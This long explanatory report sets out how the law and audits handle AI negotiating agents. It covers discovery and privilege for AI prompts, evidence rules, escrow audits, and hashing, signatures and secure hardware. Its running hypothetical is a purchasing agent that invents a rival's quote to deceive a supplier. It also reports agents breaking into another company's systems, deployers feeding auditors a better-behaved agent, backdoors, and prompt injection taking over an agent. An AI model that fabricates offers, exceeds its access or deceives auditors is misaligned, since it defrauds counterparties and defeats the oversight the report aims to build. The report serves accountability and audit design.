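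## What can each side demand once there is a lawsuit or arbitration?

If the machine-part supplier sues the buyer over the rival's $78 quote, it can demand the quote through discovery, in which each side must hand over evidence the other requests. In federal court, a party can ask for anything relevant to a claim or defence, as long as the request is proportionate to the case and no privilege applies. Each side must hand over records within its control, which for the buyer can include files that a deployer stores for it. A party can also subpoena companies outside the lawsuit, such as the model's provider.

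Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to get or give legal advice. Work-product protection covers material that someone prepares because they expect a lawsuit. A court can order a party to hand over work product if the other side badly needs the facts in it and can't get them elsewhere, but it will almost never make a party reveal a lawyer's opinions and strategy. Neither protection covers the underlying facts, such as whether a quote exists.

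Most of a purchasing agent's records fall outside both protections because they exist for an ordinary business purpose, buying a part. These records include the buyer's mandate, the deployer's system prompt, the log and any reasoning trace. Copying a lawyer on every prompt wouldn't change their purpose. The supplier could therefore obtain whichever of them bear on its claim.

A Delaware court relied heavily on such a record, a chatbot conversation, when it found in March 2026 that the games company Krafton had broken its contract with the sellers of Unknown Worlds, a studio it had bought. Krafton owed the sellers up to $250 million more under an earnout, a payment that depends on later results. Its lawyers had warned its chief executive that firing people for cause would not remove this obligation, and he had turned to a chatbot for help, according to *Chatbot Conversations Evidenced Pretextual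 Nature of Buyer’s Conduct* (2026). The court reinstated the studio's chief executive and extended the earnout period, according to Sidley's *Earnouts, AI, and Equitable Remedies*.

Discovery could also expose the buyer's $95 limit. A judge can reduce the damage with a protective order, which restricts who may see confidential material and what they may do with it. Such orders now have to cover AI agents too. In Airbnb v. Tillman, a trademark case, a defendant without a lawyer gave OpenAI's coding agent Codex access to a folder containing Airbnb's confidential files. He argued that he had uploaded nothing because the files stayed on his own drive. In December 2026, a Kansas judge ruled that giving the agent access counted as submitting the files to it, and that he had broken the protective order by not first certifying the required safeguards (Robinson (2026), in *Kansas court says an AI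 agent's folder access was submission*). A supplier that received the buyer's mandate in discovery and let its sales agent read it could violate a protective order in the same way.

### Who used the AI, and at whose request

The first important ruling on AI prompts concerned prompts written by lawyers. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, writers claimed that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on their books, and their complaint included prompts and the summaries ChatGPT gave in response. OpenAI asked for all the prompts they had tried, including those that did not support the claim (Akin Gump, *Court Protects AI Prompt Testing as Work Product in Copyright Suit*, 2026). A magistrate judge ordered the writers to hand over the results that did not support their claim. In 2024 a district judge reversed this order because lawyers had written the prompts, which revealed the lawyers' thinking. The law firm McGuireWoods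 (2024) reports that the writers had given up protection only for the prompts they used in their complaint. The same court later followed *Tremblay* in *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic*.

On 10 February 2026, two judges ruled on people who had used a chatbot without a lawyer asking them to, and reached opposite results.

In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), Judge Jed Rakoff let prosecutors read about 31 documents that the FBI had seized, which recorded a defendant's conversations with Claude. Bradley Heppner, an executive charged with defrauding investors, had used Claude to prepare reports on his possible defence after he learned that he was a target of the investigation. Rakoff found that attorney-client privilege did not cover the conversations because Claude is not a lawyer and because they were not confidential. Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to collect users'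 prompts and Claude's answers, train on both, and disclose them to third parties, including regulators. The documents did not become privileged when Heppner later sent them to his lawyers.

The lawyers admitted that they had not told Heppner to use Claude. Rakoff wrote that if they had, Claude might arguably have functioned like a professional working as the lawyer's agent, and the privilege can cover such agents. Rakoff also denied Heppner work-product protection because the lawyers had not directed him to use Claude. In his view, that protection exists to protect lawyers' thinking.

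Sohyon Warner was representing herself in an employment lawsuit in Michigan when her opponents demanded everything about her use of AI tools. In *Warner v. Gilbarco, Inc* (2026), Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti refused the demand. It came too late, and he thought the material barely relevant at best. The material was also work product, which in federal civil cases covers what a party prepares for herself. The opponents argued that she had lost this protection by using ChatGPT. Patti answered that AI programs are "tools, not persons", and that a party loses the protection only by disclosing the material to an adversary or in a way likely to reach one.

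Some of the conflict arises because one case is civil and the other is criminal. Mondaq's *Are Your Conversations With AI Shielded From Discovery?* notes that the civil rule on work product expressly covers a party's own materials, while courts in criminal cases have concentrated on lawyers' thinking. But Rakoff disagreed with an earlier civil decision from his own district, so other judges may apply his reasoning in civil cases.

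Later rulings have mostly agreed with Patti. In March 2026, a Colorado judge in Morgan v. V2X protected another self-represented litigant's AI use but required him to name the tool (Kirkland's *A Federal Court Charts a Path on AI, Protective Orders* (2026)). In June, a Texas business court protected most of the ChatGPT conversations of Kris Tate, the head of a company that had lawyers. The judge read the conversations privately, ordered the company to produce a few pages that weren't work product, and rejected *Heppner* as a guide to the Texas rule, according to National Law Review's *Everything’s Bigger in Texas, Including Work Product Protection for AI Chats*.

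Curl and Kshirsagar (2026) argue in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner* that Rakoff's ruling is flawed and would strip the privilege from a defendant who used an AI translator. But companies still have reason for caution, because the law firm Gunderson Dettmer notes in *AI Tools And Confidentiality* (2026) that most of the favourable rulings involved people without lawyers or a state rule that expressly protects a party's own materials. The firm adds that business accounts with stricter confidentiality terms help but do not settle whether the material is protected.

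These rulings matter most for an agent that handles a dispute. Suppose some parts are faulty, and the buyer's lawyer sets up an agent to negotiate a refund and tells it to accept $8,000 if necessary. The prompt is probably work product even on Rakoff's view, because a lawyer prepared it for an expected lawsuit. If a manager wrote the prompt without asking a lawyer, it would be better protected from disclosure under Patti's reasoning than under Rakoff's. Neither protection covers instructions that further a fraud, so a lawyer who told the agent to invent an engineer's report could not use either to keep the prompt secret.

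### The rival bid that nobody can find

Suppose the supplier was asking $88 per part. On 9 October the buyer's agent wrote that a rival had quoted $78, and the supplier sold 10,000 parts at $80. The rival later told the supplier that it never gave a quote. The supplier now sues for fraud and claims the $8 difference on each part, or $80,000.

The supplier generally has to prove that the statement was false, that the buyer knew this or was reckless about it, and that the supplier reasonably relied on the statement and lost money. The evidence is in several places.

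| Record | Who probably holds it | What it could show |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's messages | Both sides | Exactly what the agent claimed, and when |
| The rival's quote, or its sales records | The buyer or the rival | Whether the quote existed |
| Log of the emails and files the agent read | The deployer | Whether the agent had seen a $78 price before it wrote the message |
| Mandate and system prompt | The buyer and the deployer | Whether anyone told the agent to mention rival bids, real or not |
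| Earlier complaints and test results | The deployer | Whether people knew that the agent invented quotes |
| Raw reasoning trace | The provider, if anyone | Whether the model wrote that it was making the quote up |
| The supplier's pricing records | The supplier | Whether the quote changed its price |

A genuine email from the rival offering $78 would probably end the case. If the rival has no such email and the agent's log shows no $78 price from any source, the supplier has strong evidence that the agent made up the quote.

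Proving that the buyer knew the statement was false is harder, because courts look mainly at what people knew, and a program has no knowledge in the usual legal sense. An instruction such as "always mention a cheaper competitor" would be strong evidence against whoever wrote it. If nobody knew, the fraud claim might fail, but American contract law can still let a party cancel a contract over an innocent false statement if it was important enough.

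If the supplier also used an agent, the buyer can demand that agent's log and any trace too. A line such as "the $78 quote is probably a bluff, but $80 is still profitable" would make it much harder for the supplier to show that it relied on the quote.

### When nobody kept the reasoning

If the provider never stored the raw trace, no court can order anyone to produce it. The deployer might hold an encrypted copy, but the supplier would need the provider's help to read it. But the supplier doesn't need the trace to show that the quote was false, and the trace might not have contained the model's real reason anyway.

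If the deployer kept the model's inputs, an expert could rerun the same version of the model on them. Suppose it invents a rival quote in 12 of 40 runs. That makes the supplier's account more plausible, but doesn't prove what happened on 9 October. If the deployer had seen similar results before the sale, that would also help show recklessness.

The expert should keep a record of those runs. In an environmental lawsuit against a Shell company, the historian Naomi Oreskes wrote an expert report after her team used GPT-4o to select documents for her to read. The side that hired her said nobody had stored the experimental prompts. In November 2026 a Connecticut judge still upheld an order to disclose any prompts her team had used, because the prompts used to choose her documents were part of the basis for her opinions (Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures*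 (2026)). In September a Nevada judge had not required an expert to disclose prompts, but had required him to disclose the AI-written case summaries he had consulted (Mayer Brown's *Federal Court Splits On Disclosure Of Expert Witness AI Prompts* (2026)).

A buyer might decide to keep as few records as possible. It could delete its logs every week and choose zero data retention, under which the provider doesn't store prompts and outputs after processing them. A buyer can have honest reasons for zero retention, such as keeping the $95 off the servers of a company that also serves the supplier, but it also removes evidence that the supplier might need.

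The duty to preserve evidence limits this strategy. In the United States, the duty begins when a party should reasonably expect a lawsuit. Suppose the deployer deletes logs after 30 days and the supplier complains on 20 October that the quote was false. The buyer must then stop deleting any relevant records of its own and tell the deployer to stop deleting the logs. If the first sign of a dispute comes on 20 November instead, the October log may already be gone, and the buyer has probably done nothing wrong.

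Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e) applies when a party loses electronic records because it didn't take reasonable steps to preserve them, and they can't be replaced. The court may then order measures to repair the harm to the other side. It may presume that the records were unfavourable, or decide the whole case against the party that lost them, only if that party meant to deprive its opponent of them. The rule doesn't require anyone to create records, so a buyer whose agent never logged its reasoning has not breached it.

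Federal prosecutors may ask harder questions about a company's records. A Department of Justice (2026) memorandum, issued on 3 December, tells them that when they evaluate the compliance programme of a company that uses AI, they should consider whether its records allow a reliable account of what people told the system and what it did. Robinson (2026), in *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI*, reports that they should also examine whether zero data retention is a reasonable choice. The machine-part supplier can't enforce the memorandum, which creates no new legal duties and requires no particular way of keeping records, as Smalley (2026) reports in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*.

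The buyer also has its own reason to keep records. If the $78 quote was real but came by phone through the agent, the log may be the only proof. Deleting the log helps the buyer only if the agent lied, and the buyer usually can't know in advance whether it will. The buyer can use zero retention at the provider and still keep its own record of offers, messages and sources.

### Settlement talks are not secret

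Suppose the buyer's agent offers $30,000 to settle the $80,000 claim and admits that it can't find the quote. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 408, the supplier can't use the offer or the admission in court to prove that the buyer owes money or how much it owes. The supplier also can't use them to show that a witness has contradicted an earlier statement. A court may still admit them for another purpose, such as showing that a witness is biased.

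The rule covers only talks about a disputed claim, so the supplier can still use the agent's original message about the $78 quote, which was part of ordinary bargaining. The buyer also can't protect an old log by presenting it during settlement talks. If the agent lies to obtain the settlement, the supplier can use the lie to challenge it.

Rule 408 limits what a court may hear as evidence, but it doesn't make the talks confidential. The supplier can tell other customers about the $30,000 offer or use it to predict what the buyer's agent will do next time. Someone else suing the buyer might ask for the messages in discovery. Federal appeals courts disagree about whether settlement communications are privileged. The Sixth Circuit has recognised such a privilege, while the Federal Circuit has refused to create one. A confidentiality agreement would forbid the supplier from sharing the offer,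 though a court could still order disclosure.

### Arbitration, and a German court

In arbitration, the two sides choose a private tribunal instead of a judge. The hearings are usually closed to the public, but the parties may need a separate agreement to keep each other from talking about the case. Arbitrators generally don't have to follow the rules of evidence, so parties who want the protection of Rule 408 should write it into their agreement.

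Arbitration usually gives each side less access to the other's records than a lawsuit does. The International Bar Association's rules on evidence, which many international tribunals use as a guide, allow requests for particular documents or narrow categories of documents that matter to the outcome. The supplier could ask for messages mentioning the $78 quote between 1 and 9 October, but probably not for all of the agent's logs. If the buyer withholds those messages without a good explanation, the tribunal may infer that they would have hurt the buyer's case.

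Records held by the deployer or provider are harder to get. Under the Federal Arbitration Act, arbitrators can summon outsiders to a hearing and tell them to bring documents, but several appeals courts have ruled that arbitrators can't order outsiders to produce documents beforehand. The supplier could avoid this problem by requiring in the sales contract that the buyer keep its agent's logs and get copies from the deployer if a dispute arises.

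German courts have no general discovery. Each side mainly presents its own evidence. A judge may order a party to produce a document that either side has referred to, but may not order it to open its files so the other side can look for a claim. The supplier would have little chance of getting the system prompt without specific reasons to think it mattered.

In a German court, a supplier may be able to establish that a quote the buyer's agent cited was false without seeing the agent's prompt or any of its other records. When one side can't know the details of an event and the other easily can, the court may expect the better-informed side to supply them. If the supplier alleges that the quote never existed, the buyer may have to say who made it and when. If the buyer doesn't answer, the court can treat the allegation as admitted.

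## How can an outside auditor inspect an agent for the other side?

A court can hold the buyer responsible for the $78 quote, but only after the supplier has sued. An escrow audit can settle the matter sooner without revealing the $95 limit to the supplier, because the auditor reports only the answers to questions that both sides agreed to beforehand. The sales contract should set up the audit before the talks, because once a dispute starts, the records may be gone and each side will know which questions could hurt it.

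### An audit of the $78 quote

Suppose the two companies arrange an escrow audit on 1 October, before they negotiate over the 10,000 parts. It has six steps:

1. The parties agree on the question: "When the agent stated a rival's price, did it have an offer from that rival, at that price or lower, for the same part and quantity, that was still open?" The auditor may answer "yes", "no" or "cannot tell".
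2. The deployer deposits the agent's software, model version, system prompt and mandate with the auditor. The auditor gives the supplier a hash of the files, a short code calculated from their contents that changes if anyone alters them.
3. During the talks, the deployer's software sends the auditor a copy of each log entry as the agent works. The auditor stores these copies unread, so the deployer can't rewrite them later.
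4. A defined event opens the log. The supplier may request an audit within 60 days of signing if it names a particular message and pays a deposit.
5. The auditor reads the relevant records and reports only the answer.
6. Either side may appeal within 14 days. A second auditor then examines the same records and gives a final answer.

After the sale at $80, the rival denies having made an offer, and the supplier requests the audit. The auditor finds the agent's message about the $78 quote and searches everything the agent had received before sending it. If an email offers the part at $78, the auditor asks the rival whether the email is genuine. If no $78 price appears, the auditor answers "no". An appeal might show that the auditor overlooked an attachment, or thought a quote for 1,000 parts covered the whole order.

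The contract should also say what follows from each answer. A "no" could entitle the supplier to the $80,000 it lost, without the proof of knowledge that a fraud case requires. If "cannot tell" has no consequences for the buyer, the buyer has a reason to take rival quotes over an unrecorded phone line. To prevent this, the contract could treat a missing record as a "no" whenever the deployer had promised to keep it.

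### How answers give away the limit

The answer about the quote reveals nothing about the buyer's $95 limit, because whether a rival made an offer doesn't depend on that limit. Answers to other questions could reveal it. Suppose the supplier knows that the limit is a whole-dollar amount from $70 to $100, which leaves 31 possibilities. Each yes-or-no answer divides the remaining possibilities into two groups, so k answers can distinguish at most 2ᵏ limits. Four answers can distinguish only 16 limits, but five can distinguish 32, which is enough to identify the buyer's.

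| Question about the $95 limit | Answer | Limits still possible |
|---|---|---|
| Is it at least $86? | Yes | $86 to $100 (15 limits) |
| Is it at least $94? | Yes | $94 to $100 (7 limits) |
| Is it at least $98? | No | $94 to $97 (4 limits) |
| Is it at least $96? | No | $94 or $95 |
| Is it at least $95? | Yes | $95 |

A third possible answer can make this faster. If the auditor's "cannot tell" also depends on the limit, four answers could be enough, since four three-way answers have 3⁴ = 81 possible combinations.

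The auditor's answers can help the supplier work out the buyer's limit, even if the supplier never asks for it directly. Suppose the agent wrote "we can't pay more than $85" and the supplier asks the auditor whether that was true. If the auditor says no, only 15 possible limits remain, from $86 to $100. American law generally treats such a statement as a bluff, so the buyer can fairly exclude the question. The hash can also reveal the limit. If the supplier can guess the wording of the mandate, it can calculate the hash for all 31 possible limits and see which one matches. The auditor should therefore add a long random number to the files before calculating the hash.

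These rules would limit the damage:

- Prefer questions whose answers don't depend on the limit, such as whether a quote existed or whether the deployer takes commissions. It is also safe to ask whether the agent had authority for a price both sides have already agreed on.
- Never let the supplier choose a question after hearing an earlier answer. Five "at least" questions fixed in advance divide the 31 limits into six ranges of five or six, while five chosen one at a time find the exact figure. Other kinds of fixed question are not safe. The supplier could number the limits from 0 to 30 and ask for each of the five binary digits.
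- Allow at most two answers that bear on the limit, which leaves about eight possibilities if each answer halves the range. If the supplier will make the final offer, allow none.
- Check the worst answer as well as the average one. "Is the limit exactly $95?" usually reveals little, but a "yes" reveals everything.
- Count answers for as long as the limit stays in force. One answer after each of five orders reveals as much as five answers after one order.
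- Combine questions where possible. "Did the agent have an offer behind every rival price it cited?" produces one answer instead of one for each message.

The auditor should give the supplier no reasons with the answer, because an explanation can reveal more than the answer itself.

### Earlier uses of a go-between

Courts already have outsiders inspect secrets. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, EU judges let a regulator or court review what a company calls a trade secret. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Detroit Edison Co. v. NLRB* (1979), the secret was a set of aptitude tests. Ten workers at a Michigan power plant had applied for six instrument-maintenance jobs, and none scored high enough. Their union challenged the result and asked for the test questions, the answer sheets and each worker's score. The company refused to release the questions because the tests would stop working if applicants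 could prepare for them. An agent's policy similarly loses value when a counterparty can study it.

Detroit Edison offered to give the test questions and answer sheets to an industrial psychologist chosen by the union, who would have to keep them secret. According to the opinion on FindLaw, the union objected that it shouldn't have to "employ an outsider" for ordinary grievance work. The National Labor Relations Board ordered the company to give the tests directly to the union, with restrictions on their use. The Supreme Court rejected that order five to four. It doubted that a court could punish the union for ignoring the restrictions, and it considered accidental leaks the most realistic danger. In *National Labor Relations Board v. Detroit Edison Company*, the Sixth Circuit then refused to enforce direct delivery.

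The ruling protects a company that offers a reasonable go-between, but it doesn't give every party a right to one. The union also had some reason to object to hiring an outsider. The earlier appeals court opinion, *National Labor Relations Board v. The Detroit Edison Company* (Cetient), describes a psychologist "selected and employed by the union", so the union would presumably have had to pay. A small supplier could likewise object to paying to check a claim that the buyer chose to make. It would be fairer for the buyer to pay if the answer is "no" and the supplier to pay if it is "yes".

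Detroit Edison also disclosed much information directly to the union. Its lawyer told the U.S. Supreme Court that the union had received 146 sample questions, similar but not identical to the real ones. A deployer could likewise show suppliers sample negotiations with invented limits.

In lawsuits over software, judges often allow only the other side's outside lawyers and approved experts to read source code. They typically read it on a computer with no internet connection and may print only a few pages. Some orders also bar them from drafting patents in the same field for a year or two. Similarly, an expert who has read the buyer's mandate should not work on the supplier's pricing for a while. But a party's own expert may find it hard to forget the mandate, so a neutral expert who reports only to the court, or to both sides, is safer.

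An escrow audit can borrow the idea of a defined trigger from software escrow. A customer that depends on a program may have its maker deposit the source code with an escrow firm, which releases the code if the maker goes bankrupt or stops maintaining the program. The customer then receives all the deposited code, whereas the supplier in an escrow audit receives only an answer. A deposit can be incomplete or out of date, so some customers pay the escrow firm to check that the code works. The auditor should likewise run the deposited agent before the talks.

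AI companies have begun to accept inspections with similar restrictions. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three outside researchers spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026), the researchers had to keep to seven agreed questions, couldn't query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI redact non-public information from their report. An escrow audit also limits the questions and protects secrets. To be credible, it should let the supplier help choose the questions and prevent the buyer from editing the answers.

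### Who should choose and pay the auditor?

An auditor who wants more work has a reason to please whoever provides it. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested how much this matters in the Indian state of Gujarat, which required heavily polluting plants to get an environmental audit every year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. Some auditors had therefore probably not taken all the measurements.

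The researchers worked with the state regulator to randomly assign about half of 473 plants to a new system, which they ran for two years.

| What changed | How it changed the auditor's incentives |
|---|---|
| The researchers assigned auditors at random | A plant could no longer replace a strict auditor with a lenient one |
| Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool | The fee covered the work and didn't depend on the result |
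| Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20% of the readings without warning | An auditor who invented readings might get caught |
| In the second year, the fee ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees according to accuracy | Accurate auditors earned more |

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading within the legal limit. The new system made such false reports 80% less likely. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come simply from choosing better people. Plants under the new system also reduced their pollution. The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed.

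An escrow auditor would face a similar temptation to favor the deployer, because a deployer with thousands of customers might provide work every week, while a supplier might need only one audit in ten years. The contract could have the auditor drawn at random from a list both sides accept and paid a fixed fee from an account both sides fund in advance. A second auditor could repeat one audit in five. These repeat audits should be more conclusive than those in Gujarat, because the stored log doesn't change, whereas pollution could change between visits.

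### What does the auditor need to see?

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) classifies investigations by what the investigator can access. In its hypothetical example, a financial assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm that deployed the assistant can read the prompts and logs, and the provider can examine the weights and training data. An outside regulator can observe only the assistant's behaviour, so its conclusion is the least certain. An audit of the machine-part agent would also depend on which of these three levels of access the auditor had.

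| Access | What the auditor could learn about the $78 quote | What the auditor could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | How often the agent invents quotes in test negotiations | What happened on 9 October; behaviour that appears only in real orders |
| Prompts, mandate and logs | Whether a $78 offer had arrived, and whether anyone told the agent to cite rivals | Phone calls and other events outside the log; habits the model learned in training |
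| Weights and internal activity | Whether training may have made the model prone to deception | The offer itself, unless the auditor also has the log |

Dehghantanha and Homayoun call the middle level "grey-box" access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) uses the same term for partial access to a model's internal calculations. An auditor promised "grey-box access" might get either kind, so an audit contract should list the files the auditor will receive.

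For the $78 question, the log and prompts are more useful than the weights, because the weights don't record which emails the agent received. The deployer can supply the log and prompts without the provider's help, but getting the weights of a closed model would be much harder. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that developers decide what outsiders may see and often allow only queries.

Deeper access might help an auditor answer broader questions, such as whether the agent tends to lie. Goyal and colleagues trained small networks called probes to detect lies told by four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Access to one layer of a model's internal activity was crucial, while more data and a larger probe helped modestly. Further access didn't always help the probes detect kinds of lies that were absent from their training data. An agent's invented quote could easily be an unfamiliar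 kind of lie, so a probe's warning would justify a closer look at the log but wouldn't prove that the agent lied.

A deployer might also cheat the auditor. In another of the experiments, a developer sometimes answered an auditor's query with the model's response to a different input, and access to the model's internals was decisive for catching this. The experiment used 1,500 small classifiers, so the result may not carry over to language models, but a deployer could still send the auditor's queries to a better-behaved agent. Queries alone are also unreliable for finding backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers.

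Some questions require both tests and records. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) describes a 1980s audit of the booking system that American Airlines shared with other airlines. The audit found that the system put American's flights first, even when they were longer or more expensive. A test with planted offers could reveal the same fault in a purchasing agent, and the deployer's prompt and code might then show whether the preference was deliberate.

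### Do the new auditor laws cover negotiating agents?

Illinois became the first American state to require outside audits of leading AI developers when its governor signed SB 315 in July 2026. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), the requirement covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations. From 2028, they must hire an independent auditor every year.

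A procurement-software firm that builds its agent on someone else's model is therefore unlikely to need an audit. Its provider may well need one, but the law concerns catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. An auditor checking compliance would have no reason to look for the $78 quote. The supplier couldn't use the law to demand an audit either, because only the state's attorney general can enforce it, as Wilson Sonsini notes. A private contract could still usefully copy one provision, which gives the auditor all necessary materials but requires it to follow the developer's security and confidentiality rules (DLA Piper, 2026).

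California's AB 1405 regulates auditors but doesn't require anyone to have an audit. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) bars unregistered people from selling or conducting a "covered AI audit" from January 2029, meaning an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law. Checking whether a rival made an offer is probably not such an audit, because the question comes from a contract. If the parties asked whether the agent's controls satisfied a California consumer law, the auditor would probably have to register.

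Several of California's rules would suit an escrow audit even where they don't apply. An auditor may not review its own work, discuss employment with the company during the audit, or assign someone who had material responsibility for the subject of the audit at that company in the past year. The report must describe any material gaps in the auditor's evidence or access. But under the law, reasonable pay for an audit is not in itself a conflict of interest, so a company may choose and pay its own auditor, as the plants in Gujarat did.

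The parties would have to adapt two other rules. The California report must include the documents that support its results, and these could show the supplier the mandate, so the auditor should write a full report for the buyer and a short one for the supplier. California auditors must also keep supporting documents for at least ten years. If the log contains the $95, a private contract should let the auditor delete it once the time for appeals and lawsuits has passed.

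### Costs, updates and mistakes

Suppose an audit costs $5,000. That is worth paying on an order of 10,000 parts, where the false quote cost the supplier $80,000, but not on an order of 100 parts, where the same lie costs $800. A deployer could instead pay for one audit, covering all its customers, to check whether its software blocks any mention of a quote the agent hasn't received. The cost per order would be tiny, but the result would describe the software in general rather than a particular message.

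Occasional audits deter lying only if the buyer has to pay back more than it gained. If a lie saves the buyer $80,000 and one false quote in five is audited, the penalty for a failed audit must exceed $400,000 for the buyer to lose money on average by lying. American courts generally won't enforce a contract clause that sets damages far above the likely harm, so the parties can't rely on a large penalty. They would do better to audit every important claim that the supplier has a specific reason to doubt.

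An audit of the agent's general behaviour can also go out of date. Dehghantanha and Homayoun warn that unannounced model updates prevent an investigator from reproducing earlier behaviour. The deployer should make a new deposit whenever it changes the prompt, software or model, and the auditor should state in the report which version it covers. The deposit doesn't prove that the same version handled the real negotiation, though attestation might. The answer about the $78 quote depends less on the version, because the auditor can read what the agent received without running it again.

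Mistakes by the auditor could be expensive. If the auditor leaks the $95 and the buyer pays that price on its next 10,000 parts instead of $80, the buyer loses $150,000. An auditor may want to limit its liability to its $5,000 fee, so the buyer should insist on a higher limit and insurance to match. The supplier's risk is that the auditor carelessly accepts a forged email as a real quote. Many American courts restrict negligence claims against auditors by people who didn't hire them, so the supplier should sign the audit agreement itself, with terms that let it recover its loss from the auditor.

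## What can cryptography and secure hardware prove about an agent?

An auditor costs money and might leak the $95 limit. For some questions, the buyer can instead give the supplier a mathematical proof or a processor-signed statement that the supplier can check. The simplest of these tools show only that a document existed or that someone approved it, while more complex ones show which program ran. None shows that an agent bargains honestly, but some can verify narrower claims, such as that a rival quoted $78.

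### Fixing the mandate in advance

A hash commitment lets the buyer fix its mandate before the talks without showing it to anyone. The buyer sends the supplier a hash of the mandate on 1 October. If an auditor or a court later reads the mandate, they can recalculate the hash and compare it with the one the supplier received. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to write a second mandate with the same hash.

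As with the files deposited with an auditor, the supplier could find the limit by hashing all 31 possibilities, so the buyer first adds a long random value r:

commitment = H(r, mandate).

If r is 128 random bits, it has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. A computer testing a trillion per second would need about 10¹⁹ years to try them all with one possible limit. The buyer should choose a new r for each order. If r stayed the same, the supplier could see from an unchanged commitment that the limit had not changed.

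A dishonest buyer could still send several commitments to different limits and later open whichever suits it, so the contract should allow only one per negotiation. A commitment doesn't show that the agent followed the mandate. It also doesn't help a buyer that wants to gain an advantage by publicly binding its agent to a limit, because the supplier can't read the limit.

Hashes can also protect the agent's log. Roy and Singh (2026), in *Device-Native Autonomous Agents for Privacy-Preserving Negotiations*, describe agents that bargain from the user's own device and record each decision. The hash of each entry covers its content c and the previous entry's hash:

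hᵢ = H(cᵢ, hᵢ₋₁).

If the deployer later alters the third entry, every hash from the third onwards changes. An auditor can therefore keep only the latest hash during the talks, instead of a copy of the whole log. But the hash can't be used to recover a log that the deployer loses, or to check whether an entry was true when the software wrote it.

### Signing the agent's authority

A digital signature shows who approved a document. The buyer signs with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed that exact text. If the deployer keeps the buyer's key, the signature proves only that the deployer approved the document.

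The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, uses signed mandates to authorise purchases. According to Google's *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*, it now belongs to the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards group. A FIDO working group will also draw on Mastercard's Verifiable Intent framework (PYMNTS's *Google and Mastercard Contribute Agentic Commerce Standards to FIDO Alliance*).

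AP2 divides the agent's authority between two documents. The Checkout Mandate covers what the agent may buy and from whom. The Payment Mandate covers how much it may pay and by what method.

If the buyer is present at the end, it sees the finished order, say one part at $88, and signs both mandates for exactly that order. Neither mandate contains a price limit. If the agent will close the deal alone, the buyer signs "open" mandates in advance that name the agent's public key and set constraints, such as approved suppliers and a maximum price. The agent later signs "closed" mandates for the $88 order, and the companies that receive them check the order against the constraints. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires ordinary code to perform this check, even if a language model handles the conversation.

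The table shows what each side sees when the agent closes the deal alone.

| Information | Supplier | Card network and other payment companies |
|---|---|---|
| Part and quantity | Yes | Only a hash of the order |
| Approved suppliers | Its own name | The name of the supplier being paid |
| Final price of $88 | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum price of $95 | Not in its role as merchant | Yes |
| Bargaining tactics | No | No |

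The agent can reveal one approved supplier and hide the others because the software hashes each name separately with a random value. The supplier may still be able to count the hidden names unless the software adds decoys.

The $95 is less well protected, because a company that checks a maximum has to see it. In an example in AP2's *Payment Mandate*, the company that checks the payment can read both the $200 maximum and the $199 purchase price. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* allows a merchant to act as its own payment processor or to provide the payment credential. A supplier in that position might see the $95, reject the $88 order and ask for more. The buyer can avoid this by approving the final order itself. It could also sign a maximum of $150 and have its own software enforce the $95, as with the European attestation.

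A version of the 31-guess problem also arises in AP2. The payment companies receive a hash of an order that the merchant has signed, and they could guess the order's contents if the signature were predictable. The main specification therefore requires signatures that include fresh randomness. *AP2 Mandates*, from the related shopping protocol UCP, notes that another AP2 document allows any signature as long as the signed content is unpredictable.

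A merchant also has to know whose signature to trust. AP2 lets a user sign with a credential from an outside issuer, or lets the company behind the agent sign after the user has approved the mandate. In the second case, the merchant relies on that company's claim that the user agreed.

AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection and treats every agent as a potential attacker. The signed constraints limit the damage but still allow a bad deal. If an approved supplier's hidden instruction took over the agent, the supplier could sell it the part for $95 and every signature would be valid. The mandates and receipts can show a court what the buyer authorised, but they don't record the bargaining, so they would contain nothing about the invented $78 quote.

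NDTV Profit's *Can AI Get You A Better Deal?* reports that Anthropic's idea of having users sign a document for their agent would also rely on digital signatures. TecnoAndroid adds that agents could use these documents to check each other's mandates. The NDTV Profit article is one of several October 2026 reports that all trace back to the Financial Times' *Anthropic turns to lawyers to help AI agents strike deals* (2026). The reports describe an idea still under consideration, and Anthropic declined to comment, according to Clubic's *Les agents IA négocient à votre place*.

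Agents that check each other's mandates should each be able to reveal one clause of their own, such as the authority to buy machine parts, while keeping their price limit hidden.

### What a secure processor can attest

A signed mandate doesn't show which program is negotiating. A trusted execution environment (TEE) can help with that. It is a protected area of a processor whose contents the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. If the deployer runs the buyer's agent in a TEE, the supplier can check it as follows:

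1. An auditor reads the agent's software once and publishes its hash.
2. The processor loads the software into the TEE and calculates the hash itself. This hash is called the measurement.
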